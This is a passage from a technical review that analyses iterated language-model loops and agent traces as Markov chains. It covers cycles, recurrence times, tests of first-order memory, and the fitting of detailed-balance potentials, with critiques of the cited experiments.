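The threshold also removes arrows where cycles are most likely to appear. At p0 = 0.1 it affects only inputs that occurred ten times or more, the formulas the model had the most chances to leave and return to. Formulas that occurred as an input only once also lose their outgoing arrow, so they can't be in a cycle, but they still count towards the total. Song doesn't report how many formulas occurred only once, but in later data from the same system, Song, Cao and colleagues found that only 2,551 of 7,484 formulas had been sampled more than once. If the proportion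 was similar here, about two-thirds of the formulas couldn't have been in a cycle.

The remaining graph is sparse, with 3,349 arrows among roughly 3,370 formulas. By a rough calculation, placing that many arrows at random would put at most about 2% of the formulas in cycles on average, so a figure of 2% is no evidence that the model avoids returning to earlier formulas. The graph is sparse partly because of the threshold and partly because the model often writes formulas that nobody has fed back to it yet.

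IdeaSearchFitter's scoring also discourages cycles. The graph includes only the updates that the system kept after applying its constraints and scores. Song, Cai and colleagues explain that the prompt contains some of the best formulas so far. The system keeps several separate populations of formulas, called *islands*, and every few rounds it refills the worst ones with the best formulas from the whole search. A formula with a poor score is therefore unlikely to become an input again. If the system accepted only improvements, there could be no cycles, because a score can't rise at every step and end where it started. The 22 components show that the filter is looser than that.

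Song reports only the effect of changing the threshold, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each factor contributes. That would require running the search again with the scoring off and comparing the graphs at several thresholds, including zero.

### Data in which cycles are common

Song, Cao and colleagues provide some of the missing comparison in their later paper, which is mainly about assigning a potential to each state. They ran IdeaSearchFitter on data about fluid flow in rough pipes without applying the 0.1 threshold, and set the system to choose earlier formulas almost uniformly, with little preference for the best ones. They recorded 50,228 transitions, of which 21,697 were distinct.

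In 1,373 pairs of formulas, the model went from each formula to the other at least once, making a closed walk of two steps. Scattering 21,697 arrows at random among 7,484 states would produce about four such pairs. Some of the excess probably arises because a few formulas occur very often as both inputs and outputs, but returning to an earlier formula was clearly not rare. There were also 620 sets of three formulas with transitions between every pair. The dataset, the sampling and the threshold all changed between the two experiments, so the results don't show which change mattered most.

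Cycles were even more common in a word game by the same researchers. The prompt asked for a new word whose letters add up to 100, with A counting as 1 and Z as 26. It didn't name a target word or ask the model to get closer to anything. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, produced 645 different words, and 630 of them (97.7%) were in a single strongly connected component. The other 15 each appeared only once and were never used as inputs, so the experiment couldn't show whether they lead back to the rest.

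Whether a cycle survives a threshold can depend on whether researchers count failed attempts, as another model in the word game shows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 3,542 attempts starting from "ATTITUDE". All but 62 failed, because the new word's letters didn't add up to 100 or the model repeated the word it had been given. "PERSONAL" came up 31 times, and all 3,500 attempts from "PERSONAL" led back to "ATTITUDE". The step to "PERSONAL" makes up 0.9% of all attempts, so a threshold of 0.1 would remove it and break the cycle, but the cycle would stay if researchers counted only valid outputs, because the step makes up 50% of those. The rule in *Where to Search* uses the pairs that the system retained, so it would keep this cycle.

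These results make it hard to defend the assumption that closed walks are rare for language-model agents in general. The assumption may hold where a prompt or filter steadily pushes the agent in one direction, and then Song's original inequality for intermediate states is nearly safe to use. A loop in which the model is only prompted for another valid output needs the corrected inequality.

### Whether the index predicts anything

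Neither experiment in *Where to Search* reports a critical parameter or a coverage index for any pair of states. The formula search would have been a good place to test the index because, according to Song, Cai and colleagues, the dataset belongs to a benchmark family with known true equations. Song could have calculated the index from various starting formulas to the true one, then checked whether a higher index went with faster discovery. The paper leaves detailed validation to future work, although it also proposes using the index to train agents.

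A graph built from recorded runs would make such a test difficult, since an unobserved arrow looks the same as one that doesn't exist. Longer runs tend to reveal more arrows, and each new arrow can only lower the critical parameter. If we ignore the threshold, two agents with the same true graph could get different scores because one ran longer.

As of December 2026, no other research group appears to have used or criticised the index, and Song, Cao and colleagues do not cite *Where to Search* in their later paper.

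*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) treats safety testing as a search through an agent's possible trajectories within a fixed budget. Its safety score depends on how likely those trajectories are under the decoding settings the agent will actually use, whereas Song's critical parameter gives equal weight to all permitted paths of the same length. The search method, BOA, found unsafe behaviour that greedy runs and ordinary sampling missed.

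*GenCtrl* (2026) estimates which outputs a user can get from a model in a dialogue. It picks starting states and user inputs at random, runs the dialogues and records the outputs. The paper derives a bound on how many samples are needed for a given level of error, so the method doesn't require drawing the graph first. It is designed to find which outputs are reachable, while the coverage index is an attempt to rank them by how hard they are to reach.

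## The loop as a Markov chain: repetition, cycles and new text

The coverage index doesn't measure how often a loop takes each path. To find out how often the loop visits each text, we need the probability of each step. We can then use Markov chain theory to describe the loop's long-run behaviour, if the next text depends only on the current one.

### From a prompt to a table of probabilities

A fixed model, prompt and decoding setting define a *transition kernel*, which is the transition matrix for every text the model could read or write. The model writes one token at a time, so each entry is the product of the probabilities of the output's tokens. If the four tokens of a short rewrite have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the rewrite has a probability of about 0.32.

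The rewriting loop that Geng and colleagues study is memoryless by construction, because earlier sentences can influence the next one only through the latest one. Random variation from the hardware doesn't change this, since it becomes part of the transition kernel.

*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics …* (Pakniyat, 2026), which treats language models as control systems, proves a matching result for single tokens. A model that keeps writing, with its context cut to a fixed length, is a Markov chain with finitely many states. Such a chain has at least one *stationary distribution*, a set of probabilities for the states that stay the same after another step. In the made-up table for the three prologue sentences, the stationary distribution is 0 for B, 7/15 for C and 8/15 for N.

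### Transient states, recurrent classes and the first repeat

In that table, the loop can leave B but never return to it, so B is *transient*. C and N form a *recurrent class*, a set of states that the chain never leaves once it enters, and in which it keeps returning to every state. A finite chain has at least one recurrent class and may have many. A fixed point is a recurrent class with one state, and Llama's greedy cycle is a recurrent class with two.

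Because nobody can write out the kernel of a real loop to find its recurrent classes, Geng and colleagues record the *first recurrence time*, the first round whose sentence exactly matches an earlier one in the run. Qwen's greedy run returned to its opening sentence in round 2, so its first recurrence time was 2. Llama's was 3 because it repeated its first rewrite in round 3. A run with no repeat in 50 rounds gets the value 51.

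A first repeat guarantees a cycle under greedy decoding but not under sampling. In the made-up table, B follows itself with probability 0.1. A run that repeats B in this way has a first recurrence time of 1, but it will soon leave B and never return. Geng and colleagues interpret a short recurrence time as early entry into a fixed point or short cycle, but that interpretation is reliable only for greedy runs.

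### What happened over 50 and 500 rounds

Geng and colleagues took the first sentence of 150 documents from each of three collections: book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. They had four models from 2024 or earlier (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini) rephrase each sentence for 50 rounds, once with greedy decoding and once with sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9.

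Greedy runs typically fell into a fixed point or a short cycle after a few rounds. Sampled runs produced far more distinct sentences, though this varied by model. Starting from the same prologue sentence, Qwen kept alternating between "begin" and "start" even when sampling. Llama's five-word sentence grew to 36 words by round 50 and described how the prologue lays "a solid foundation" for later events.

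Longer opening sentences also usually led to more distinct rewrites, most clearly for GPT-4o-mini sampling from book summaries, where the correlation was 0.64. For film scripts, the correlation was weak or absent.

For round-trip translation, the team compared sampled output from GPT-4o-mini with Google Translate, which behaved almost deterministically and produced less variety. One GPT-4o-mini run, through French, started from "Elizabeth reads through Darcy's letter with a mixture of emotions." The first round changed this to "Elizabeth read Darcy's letter with a mix of emotions", and the English stayed the same for ten rounds. Then "mixture" came back for two rounds before "mix" returned, so the repeated sentence was not a fixed point.

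To check whether 50 rounds was too short, the team ran GPT-4o-mini's sampled rephrasing for 500:

| | Film scripts | Book summaries | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distinct sentences in the first 50 rounds | 24.1 | 24.2 | 30.7 |
| Mean distinct sentences in 500 rounds | 104.2 | 105.6 | 162.8 |
| Runs with at most three distinct sentences in the last 50 rounds | 7.3% | 11.3% | 5.3% |
| Runs with a never-before-seen sentence in the last 50 rounds | 67.3% | 66.0% | 76.0% |

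Many outputs in the first 50 rounds were repeats, but roughly two-thirds or more of the runs were still producing new sentences after round 450. Most runs kept returning to some common wordings between new ones.

The amount of repetition also depends on the unit of text. When GPT-4o-mini rephrased whole paragraphs, exact repeats of a paragraph were uncommon within 50 rounds, but individual sentences often repeated. In one run, "Hooray for best friends!" appeared in all 50 rounds.

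Geng and colleagues then estimated a kernel for each 500-round run. Sentences that occurred at least five times became states, usually about ten per run, and a single "tail" state covered all other sentences. They fitted the kernel to the first half of a run and tested it on the second half.

One test used Kac's formula, which gives the average number of rounds before a state returns as 1/π, where π is the state's stationary probability. For C, this would be 15/7, or about 2.1, rounds. On a logarithmic scale, the predicted gaps correlated with the real gaps in the second half, with coefficients between 0.53 and 0.73. But the stationary distribution predicted the second half's sentence frequencies slightly worse than the first half's frequencies did.

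Geng and colleagues' runs had not settled after hundreds of rounds, but the Markov chains fitted to them would settle within about 20. The *spectral gap* measures how quickly a chain approaches its stationary distribution, whatever its starting point. With a gap of 0.30, the smallest they report, roughly 70% of the remaining deviation from that distribution survives each round, which leaves less than a thousandth after 20 rounds. Geng and colleagues cite a narrow gap in concluding that the runs had not settled, but their gaps of 0.30 to 0.41 are not narrow for runs of this length.

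The tail state is probably one reason for the mismatch. It combines sentences that lead straight back to the common wordings with others that lead further away, and the fitted chain treats them the same. The estimation method also added half a count to every possible transition, so a sentence that occurred only five times had about as many artificial transitions as real ones. This makes a fitted chain appear to settle faster than it does.

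### Why diversity can rise or fall

The number of distinct sentences in a single run can only grow. Diversity across runs is another matter. Suppose we start a thousand runs and compare their sentences in the same round. *Entropy* measures how widely those sentences are spread: it is 0 bits if they are all the same and 1 bit if they are split equally between two wordings. The made-up table for B, C and N gives these values:

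| Starting sentences | Entropy at the start | After one round | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs at B | 0 bits | 1.30 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Equal shares at B, C and N | 1.58 bits | 1.18 bits | 1.00 bits |

The same operator raises diversity in the first case and lowers it in the second. Geng and colleagues note that entropy could never fall if the kernel were *doubly stochastic*, meaning that its columns as well as its rows sum to 1. In the made-up table, the column for B sums to 0.1 and the column for C to 1.5, because the loop favours C over B. A language model that favours some wordings over others will break the condition in the same way.

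Geng and colleagues prove that the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, never grows when the same kernel acts on both. A loop's distribution can therefore never move further from a stationary one, but it doesn't have to get closer, so a loop may never approach one final distribution.

In Llama's greedy cycle, the stationary distribution is half C and half N. A run that starts at C is certain to be at N after one round and back at C after two. Its probability distribution therefore diverges from the stationary one by 1 bit at the start and in every later round. It never converges because the chain is *periodic*, returning to each state every two rounds.

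The chain also fails to converge to a single limit when it has more than one recurrent class. If two texts are fixed points, a run that starts at either stays there, and any mixture of the two is stationary. A rewriting loop that preserved meaning perfectly would have many recurrent classes, since a sentence about prologues and one about Darcy's letter could never end up in the same class. If every start led to the same limit, the loop would eventually destroy all information about its starting text.

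*Ergodic* chains, which have one recurrent class and no fixed period, approach the same long-run distribution from every starting point. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) uses this condition for loops that repeatedly transform an image. If text length is limited and sampling has no cutoff, every possible rewrite has at least a tiny probability, so the loop is ergodic in principle. The long-run distribution may be irrelevant in practice, because moving from one topic to another could take far longer than anyone would run the loop.

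### Alternating prompts and models

Suppose a loop alternates between a prompt that asks for formal wording and one that asks for casual wording. The next output then depends on which prompt is applied as well as on the current sentence, so the sentence alone is no longer a complete state. Adding the next prompt to the state restores a single fixed kernel. A sentence N now corresponds to two different states, (N, formal prompt next) and (N, casual prompt next), so a repeated sentence no longer proves that the loop has entered a cycle, even under greedy decoding.

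A loop that picks its prompt at random each round doesn't need the extra information. If it picks each of two prompts with probability 1/2, its kernel is the average of the two prompts' kernels, which is itself a fixed kernel on sentences.

Geng and colleagues found that alternating prompts produced more distinct sentences than a single prompt under the same sampling settings, but some sentences still reappeared. The same was true when they alternated between GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

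### Two-step cycles in paraphrasing

Exact matching misses runs that almost repeat. Wang and colleagues had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds and checked whether each text resembled the one from two rounds earlier. They used a temperature of 0.6 but generated ten candidates each round and passed on the most probable one, so the procedure was closer to greedy decoding than to ordinary sampling.

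Their periodicity score is 1 minus the average edit distance between each text and the one two rounds earlier, with the distance scaled from 0 (identical texts) to 1. Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86.

A perfect two-step cycle scores 1, but so does a fixed point, and a loop that changes only one word per round also scores highly. Comparing all pairs of rounds gives better evidence for cycles. Even-numbered texts resembled one another, as did odd-numbered ones, while neighbouring texts differed more. With an elaborate prompt demanding varied wording, the score for GPT-4o-mini on paragraphs fell from 0.80 to 0.67. With this prompt, texts two rounds apart had an average edit distance of 0.33, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase.

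Wang and colleagues trace the cycles to the fact that a text is always a valid paraphrase of its own paraphrase, so the way back stays open. They measured how predictable each earlier text was, given the later one. Going back was hard to predict at first but became nearly as predictable as going forward. (*Detailed balance*, a stricter condition, requires equal traffic in both directions.)

Other reversible tasks also scored highly, including polishing a text (0.86) and simplifying it (0.83). Translation between English and Chinese scored 0.87 and switching between formal and informal style scored 0.65, but those tasks alternate by design, so some two-step pattern is inevitable. Each translation, for example, is in the same language as the text two steps earlier.

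The cycles persisted at temperatures up to 1.5, with a random choice among four prompts, and with switching among four models. Editing 5% of the text after each round weakened them a little. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73, and swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

When Wang and colleagues required each paraphrase to differ from the previous two texts, they got three-step cycles. After A and B, the model writes a third text, C, and can then return to A because only B and C are ruled out. The state is now the last two texts, so the cycle consists of the pairs AB, BC and CA.

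These results are compatible with the 500-round runs, which kept producing new sentences. A loop can alternate between two families of wording while changing a word or two each time, so that no sentence repeats exactly. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes an earlier study in which repeatedly refactored code also sometimes switched among a few variants, depending on the prompt.

### Fitting a chain to an agent's steps

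Tool-using agents are harder to model as Markov chains. Pakniyat treats a tool's result as a jump that comes from outside the model. If someone edits a web page between two runs, the same transcript can lead to different results. A growing transcript also never repeats, so its transition probabilities cannot be estimated by counting.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) replaces the transcript with a label for the current step, such as "plan", "tool call" or "retry". Its software, TraceToChain, describes each step by features such as its tool type and any error code, then groups similar steps under one label. It counts the transitions between labels and fits an *absorbing chain*, in which every run eventually enters a success or failure state and stays there.

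Here is a made-up chain with two labels:

| From | to plan | to tool call | to success | to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Tool call | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

An agent that starts at "plan" has a 0.4 chance of succeeding on the next step and a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of being back at "plan" after two steps. Its chance of success is therefore 0.4 within one step, 0.56 within three and 0.624 within five, and approaches 2/3. The matrix form of this calculation uses (I − Q)⁻¹, where Q holds the transition probabilities between labels other than success and failure. This is the inverse from Song's path sums with p set to 1, and its entries are the expected numbers of visits to each label.

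All of this assumes that the current label is enough to predict the next one. To test the assumption, TraceToChain compares a *first-order* model, which uses only the current label, with a *second-order* model, which also uses the one before. The second-order model can always fit the data at least as well because it has more adjustable probabilities. The *Akaike information criterion*, or AIC, corrects for this:

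AIC = 2k − 2ℓ

Here k is the number of adjustable probabilities and ℓ is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the model fits better. A lower AIC is better. With five labels and two outcomes, a first-order model has 5 × 6 = 30 adjustable probabilities. A second-order model has about 25 × 6 = 150, so its AIC is lower only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 120.

A second check, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares how many steps successful runs took with how many the fitted chain predicts. TraceToChain accepts the chain only if it passes both checks.

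The researchers generated 30 sets of traces from a known first-order chain, and the software accepted all 30. For another 15 sets, generated from a second-order chain, the timing check alone rejected none, while the AIC comparison rejected all 15. A chain can therefore predict when runs succeed and still misrepresent the steps that lead to success.

They also generated 400 traces for each of seven synthetic agent frameworks, fitted chains to half the traces and tested them on the rest. The predicted chance of success within a given number of steps was off by at most 0.053. But these traces, too, came from absorbing chains, with some noise added. The experiment shows that the software can recover a Markov chain when there is one, but, as the paper acknowledges, it provides no evidence that real agents behave like one.

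### What coarse labels leave out

A memoryless process can appear to have memory when labels replace its full states. Suppose an agent repeatedly searches for a bug, edits the code, searches for the tests and runs them, always in that order. If both searches are labelled "search", half of them are followed by "edit" and half by "run". A first-order chain over these labels would predict that after an edit and a search, the agent edits again with probability 0.5, although it always runs the tests at that point. Adding the previous label to the state fixes the problem here, much as adding the schedule does for alternating prompts, but it multiplies the number of states and leaves fewer observations for each.

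Tests on agent traces have found this kind of memory. *SafetyDrift* (2026), which describes a monitor for unsafe agent behaviour, reports that a first-order model predicted the next state correctly 75.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 81.6% when the model used the last two states and 83.6% when it used the last three. A statistical test rejected the first-order assumption, but the developers kept the first-order model because it takes less computation to run.

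In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) extracted action graphs with 7 to 43 states from twelve public datasets. On five of the datasets, they measured how well different models predicted the next action, in bits of surprise per step. A model that used only the frequency of each action averaged 2.44 bits. Using the last action cut this to 0.93, and their best model, which used up to seven recent actions, reached 0.73. The last action therefore provides most of the information useful for prediction, but a first-order chain misses the additional information in earlier actions.

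Cho and colleagues also found that one graph built from four models' traces could replay every model's traces perfectly, which they take as evidence that the surrounding software shapes behaviour more than the model does. A graph that includes all four models' transitions would be expected to do this, so their finding that separate graphs for the models shared 80–92% of their main transitions is stronger evidence.

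Another test checks whether the observed two-step probabilities match the one-step transition matrix multiplied by itself, as they should in a first-order chain with a fixed kernel. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applies this test to phases inferred from models' reasoning. The match was closer than for shuffled sequences, and in a separate comparison, first-order Markov models were selected for most runs of reasoning models. The second result is better evidence for a first-order chain, because a closer match than shuffled sequences shows only that order matters. Whether one step of memory is enough seems to depend on how the states are labelled.

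Pooling runs can create apparent memory too. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) combines tool calls from ten simulated worlds into one chain, and also estimates each world separately to see how much they vary. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 0.9 chance of success, and half are hard, with a 0.1 chance. The average is 0.5, so a single chain predicts that two attempts at the same task both succeed 25% of the time. The true figure is 41%, because a task that the agent completes on the first attempt is probably easy.

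It can be hard to separate memory from such hidden differences when each answer in a conversation is reduced to one of two labels. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) labelled each answer by whether it showed a behaviour such as refusal. They then added the probability of staying in one state to the probability of staying in the other. The sum would be 1 if answers did not depend on the previous answer. For refusals it was 1.57 on one set of questions and 1.59 on another. Answers two and three turns back also had a smaller effect.

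However, the conversations placed similar questions next to each other, so two refusals in a row could simply reflect two similar questions. Simhi and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B with the question held fixed and the preceding state varied. The sums for refusals were only 1.17 and 1.05. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different selections of models and questions. Still, some of the apparent memory probably came from the questions, which the two labels leave out.

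## Detailed balance and the idea that each state has a potential

A transition table gives the probability of every move and of its reverse. Song, Cao and colleagues compare the two. They argue that every text a loop can produce has a potential, similar to a height on a hillside, and that language models tend to move towards lower potential. If they are right, the potentials of two texts are enough to work out which direction between them is more likely, and by how much.

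### Equal traffic in both directions

*Detailed balance* holds when a loop, over a long run, goes from f to g as often as it goes from g to f, for every pair of states. If π(f) is the long-run share of rounds spent at f, and P(g|f) is the probability of going from f to g in one round, then

π(f) × P(g|f) = π(g) × P(f|g)

The made-up table for the prologue sentences meets this condition. The loop spends 7/15 of its rounds at C and leaves for N with probability 0.8, so it makes that move in 37% of rounds. It spends 8/15 of its rounds at N and leaves for C with probability 0.7, which also comes to 37%. Any sequence of states from this loop is therefore as likely as the same sequence in reverse. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* (2026) uses detailed balance as a null hypothesis because Markov chains with this reversibility least resemble a fixed sequence of behaviours.

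Rearranging the equation and taking natural logarithms gives

ln [P(g|f) / P(f|g)] = V(f) − V(g), where V(f) = −ln π(f)

V is the *potential*. The states that the loop visits most often have the lowest potential. A drop of 0.69 from f to g means that the move is twice as likely as its reverse, and a drop of 2.3 means ten times as likely. (Physicists multiply V by an inverse temperature, β, which is set to 1 here.)

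Take three states, with any leftover probability going to staying put:

| Move | Probability | Reverse move | Probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.4 | 2 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.3 | 3 to 2 | 0.4 | −0.29 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.2 | 1 to 3 | 0.3 | −0.41 |

The product of the transition probabilities is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.024 going forwards, from 1 to 2 to 3 to 1, and 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024 going backwards, from 1 to 3 to 2 to 1. The log ratios therefore sum to zero, apart from rounding. If we set the height of state 1 to 0, then state 2 has height −0.69, state 3 has height −0.41, and the step from state 3 to state 1 leads back to 0.

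If the probability of going from state 3 to state 1 is doubled to 0.4, the log ratios sum to 0.69. No potential fits, because state 1 would need two different values. In 1,000 rounds, there are about 113 moves from 1 to 2 but only about 89 back. The moves from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1 have the same surplus of 24, so there is one net trip around the three states about every 41 rounds.

If every state in a chain can reach every other, detailed balance holds exactly when the product of the probabilities around every closed loop is the same in both directions. A chain with only two states always meets this condition, including Llama's greedy cycle between C and N. The three-step cycles that Wang and colleagues got by ruling out the last two texts run in one direction only, so for an exact cycle of that kind the reverse product is zero and detailed balance fails.

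### The least-action fit

Measured probabilities contain noise, so log ratios around a real loop never sum to exactly zero. Song, Cao and colleagues therefore look for the set of heights that fits best overall. They minimise a quantity that they call the *action*, a term from mechanics:

S = sum over all moves of P(g|f) × K(V(f) − V(g)), with K(x) = e^(−x/2)

The *violation function* K is above 1 for a move uphill and below 1 for a move downhill, so S is large if the loop often goes uphill.

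With only two states, we can find the minimum by hand. Let a be the probability of going from f to g, b the probability of returning, and x the drop in potential from f to g. The action is a·e^(−x/2) + b·e^(x/2). Increasing x shrinks the first term and grows the second, and the minimum is at x = ln(a/b), the log ratio that detailed balance gives. If b is 0, however, the action keeps shrinking as x grows, so no finite x minimizes it.

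The paper proves that the action is convex, which means that it has no false minimum in which a fitting program could get stuck. The proof doesn't assume detailed balance, so the method can produce heights for a chain that circulates. Fitting the unbalanced three-state example gives:

| Move | Log ratio | Fitted drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 2 to 3 | −0.29 | −0.50 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.07 |

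The fitted drops sum to zero, as they must for any set of heights, but the log ratios don't. Still, the correlation between the two columns is 0.87 if we count each pair in both directions, and the three most likely moves (1 to 2, 3 to 2 and 3 to 1) all go downhill. So neither a high correlation nor a majority of downhill moves is enough to establish detailed balance.

The same problem comes up when voters compare candidates in pairs and prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) splits such preferences into a part that follows from one overall ranking and a remainder that includes the cycles. In the unbalanced example, ordinary least squares leaves a remainder of 0.23 on each arrow, a third of the total imbalance. Reporting the size of this remainder would show how far a loop departs from detailed balance.

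### The word game

Song, Cao and colleagues collected about 20,000 generations from each of three models in their game of finding words whose letters add up to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5 different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash 13, and GPT-5 Nano 645.

Claude's results can't test detailed balance. Claude moved in both directions only between ATTITUDE and each of PERSONAL, PROBLEM and DISCIPLINE, so there is no loop of three words, and a potential would fit whatever the probabilities were. Claude also moved from BUZZY and TURKEY to ATTITUDE but never from ATTITUDE to either, so the fitted potentials of those two words are infinite.

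The heights also depend on whether researchers count failed attempts. The paper counts every attempt, which puts PERSONAL 4.7 above ATTITUDE. But nearly all of Claude's attempts from ATTITUDE failed, and counting only the valid ones reduces the difference to 0.69. Most of the apparent drop into ATTITUDE therefore comes from Claude's difficulty finding any other valid word.

To check whether the starting words determined the result, the researchers started 100 chains from different strings, including nonsense such as TTTTT, and ran each for ten steps. Claude reached ATTITUDE in 89 of them and Gemini in 99. This is good evidence that both models tend strongly towards that word, but such a tendency doesn't require transitions among the other words to satisfy detailed balance.

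GPT-5 Nano's graph contains loops, so it allows a real test of detailed balance. The researchers found 140 triplets, sets of three words with observed moves in both directions between every pair. For each triplet, they summed the logarithms of the three forward probabilities and compared the result with the sum for the reverse direction. The two sums agreed within measurement error.

But that error can be large when counts are small, because the relative error of a count of N is about 1/√N. If each of the six moves in a triplet occurred only twice, the error on the comparison would be about 1.7, more than twice the imbalance of 0.69 in the three-state example. Detecting that imbalance reliably in a single triplet would take about 50 observations of each move.

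### The formula search and the added tasks

The other main experiment used the 50,228 transitions that IdeaSearchFitter made on the pipe-flow data. Across 1,317 pairs of states with moves in both directions, the correlation between the log ratios and the fitted drops in potential was 0.92. The forward and reverse totals were also roughly equal in 620 triplets. A different violation function, ln(1 + e^(−x)), gave nearly the same potentials.

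The supplement to the October 2026 revision adds three tasks for Qwen2.5-72B. It also includes two control agents whose states have no meaning for the model. The model receives a string of random integers and predicts the next integer, and software uses the prediction as the seed for a new random string.

The researchers ran two kinds of simulated data through the same fit to interpret the correlations. The "floor" keeps the number of moves out of each state but randomizes their destinations. The "ceiling" draws moves from a table that satisfies detailed balance.

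| Agent | States | Two-way pairs | Correlation | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula search | 7,484 | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 Nano, letters sum to 100 | 645 | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Qwen, five-letter words starting with S | 206 | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Qwen, integers whose digits sum to 15 | 41 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Qwen, letter sum divisible by 10 | 69 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
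| Qwen, random strings | 66 | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 Nano, random strings | 64 | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |

The meaningful tasks all score higher than the random ones, but the added tasks provide little evidence for that pattern. The correlation of 0.84 comes from seven pairs, and even if those pairs were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.24 to 0.98. Of the added tasks, only the one with five-letter words has a substantial number of pairs, and its correlation of 0.58 is not far above the 0.43 for Qwen's random strings.

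The test may also be stricter for the random controls. GPT-5 Nano's control has 455 two-way pairs among 64 states, so a violation could appear in at least 392 independent loops, whereas seven pairs can form at most three. Qwen's control also pools five model sizes, while the three Qwen tasks use a single size, and averaging several balanced tables can produce an unbalanced table.

The floor is an especially weak comparison for the formula search. Random destinations rarely produce moves in both directions between the same two states in such a large graph, so the floor of 0.00 probably comes from very few pairs. A better control would keep the real two-way pairs and shuffle their log ratios, which would remove only the agreement around loops.

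Song, Cao and colleagues also checked whether rarely sampled formulas were responsible for the high correlation. Keeping only formulas with at least 50 recorded outgoing moves reduced the number of pairs from 1,373 to 615 and the correlation from 0.92 to 0.82. The chi-squared per degree of freedom rose from about 0.85 to 1.2. This statistic should be close to 1 if noise alone explains the deviations, and with 615 independent pairs it would typically vary by only about 0.06. The researchers attribute the increase to a slight mismatch between the overall fit and this subset. It could also mean that small violations of detailed balance show up with enough data, and they acknowledge elsewhere that the deviation isn't zero.

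### What going downhill means

The paper reports that 69.56% of the formula agent's strong transitions went down the fitted potential. A 50% baseline is too low for comparison, because the fitting procedure sets the potential so that likely moves go downhill. The unbalanced three-state example scores 100% on this measure. A fair baseline would come from applying the same procedure to moves with randomised directions.

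A lower potential doesn't mean a better answer. The researchers found that the model's direction helped when the agent started from formulas that fit poorly, but stopped matching the goal of the search once the fit was good. They suggest making the agent more directional early in the search and less so later.

A majority vote can make an agent more directional. The agent generates several candidates and moves only if enough of them match. Suppose a move has probability 0.1, its reverse has probability 0.05, and at least three of five candidates must match. The probabilities fall to about 0.0086 and 0.0012, so their ratio rises from 2 to 7.4 and the drop in potential rises from 0.69 to 2.0. When the probabilities are small, requiring n matching candidates multiplies every drop by roughly n. However, most votes then fail to produce a move.

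### The moves that never came back

Triplets and two-way pairs include only moves seen in both directions, so they select the part of the graph where the loop is most reversible. In the formula search, 18,935 pairs had moves in only one direction and 1,373 had moves in both. For GPT-5 Nano's words, 8,805 pairs had moves in only one direction and 329 had moves in both. The reported correlations therefore cover about 7% and about 4% of the connected pairs, although these pairs may account for a larger share of all moves.

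The researchers tested the one-way pairs indirectly. Suppose the loop left g ten times, going to f once, and left f 20 times, never going to g. The probability of moving from g to f is then about 0.1 and that of the reverse move is probably below 0.05, so the potential of f should be at least 0.69 lower than that of g. Most of the pairs they plotted satisfied such inequalities. But most one-way pairs involve a move that occurred only once, so the estimate of its probability is very rough.

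This selection also matters for Song's earlier finding that the same system's graph has almost no cycles. Taken literally, the two results conflict, because if a loop keeps going from f to g but can never return directly, the transitions in the two directions can't balance. A graph with no closed walks at all can satisfy detailed balance only if the loop eventually stops moving between states.

They can be reconciled if the return moves exist but are rare. When a move lowers the potential by more than 2.3, its reverse has a probability below 0.1, so the earlier paper's threshold of 0.1 would remove the reverse arrow even with perfect data. The fitted potentials in the later formula search had a standard deviation of 4.37. If they follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen formulas differ by 4.9 on average, and a difference of that size makes one direction more than 100 times as likely as the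 other. A loop that satisfies detailed balance with potentials like these would look almost free of cycles after thresholding.

However, a loop in which most returns were impossible would look the same. The later dataset averages fewer than seven recorded moves per formula, far too few to distinguish a return probability of 0.1% from zero. The two papers are compatible, but the near-absence of cycles in the earlier one is not evidence for detailed balance.

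### Potentials or rules

Song, Cao and colleagues infer from these experiments that models may generate text by learning potential functions rather than sets of rules and strategies. They also suggest that these potentials may be shared across different models and prompts.

The first inference doesn't follow, because simple rules can produce detailed balance. Suppose a model ignores the word it receives and picks its answer from a fixed list, choosing common words more often. If it picks g with probability q(g), the long-run share of g is also q(g). The model then moves from f to g at a long-run rate of q(f) × q(g), and from g to f at the same rate. Detailed balance therefore holds, and the potential only measures how rarely the model picks each word.

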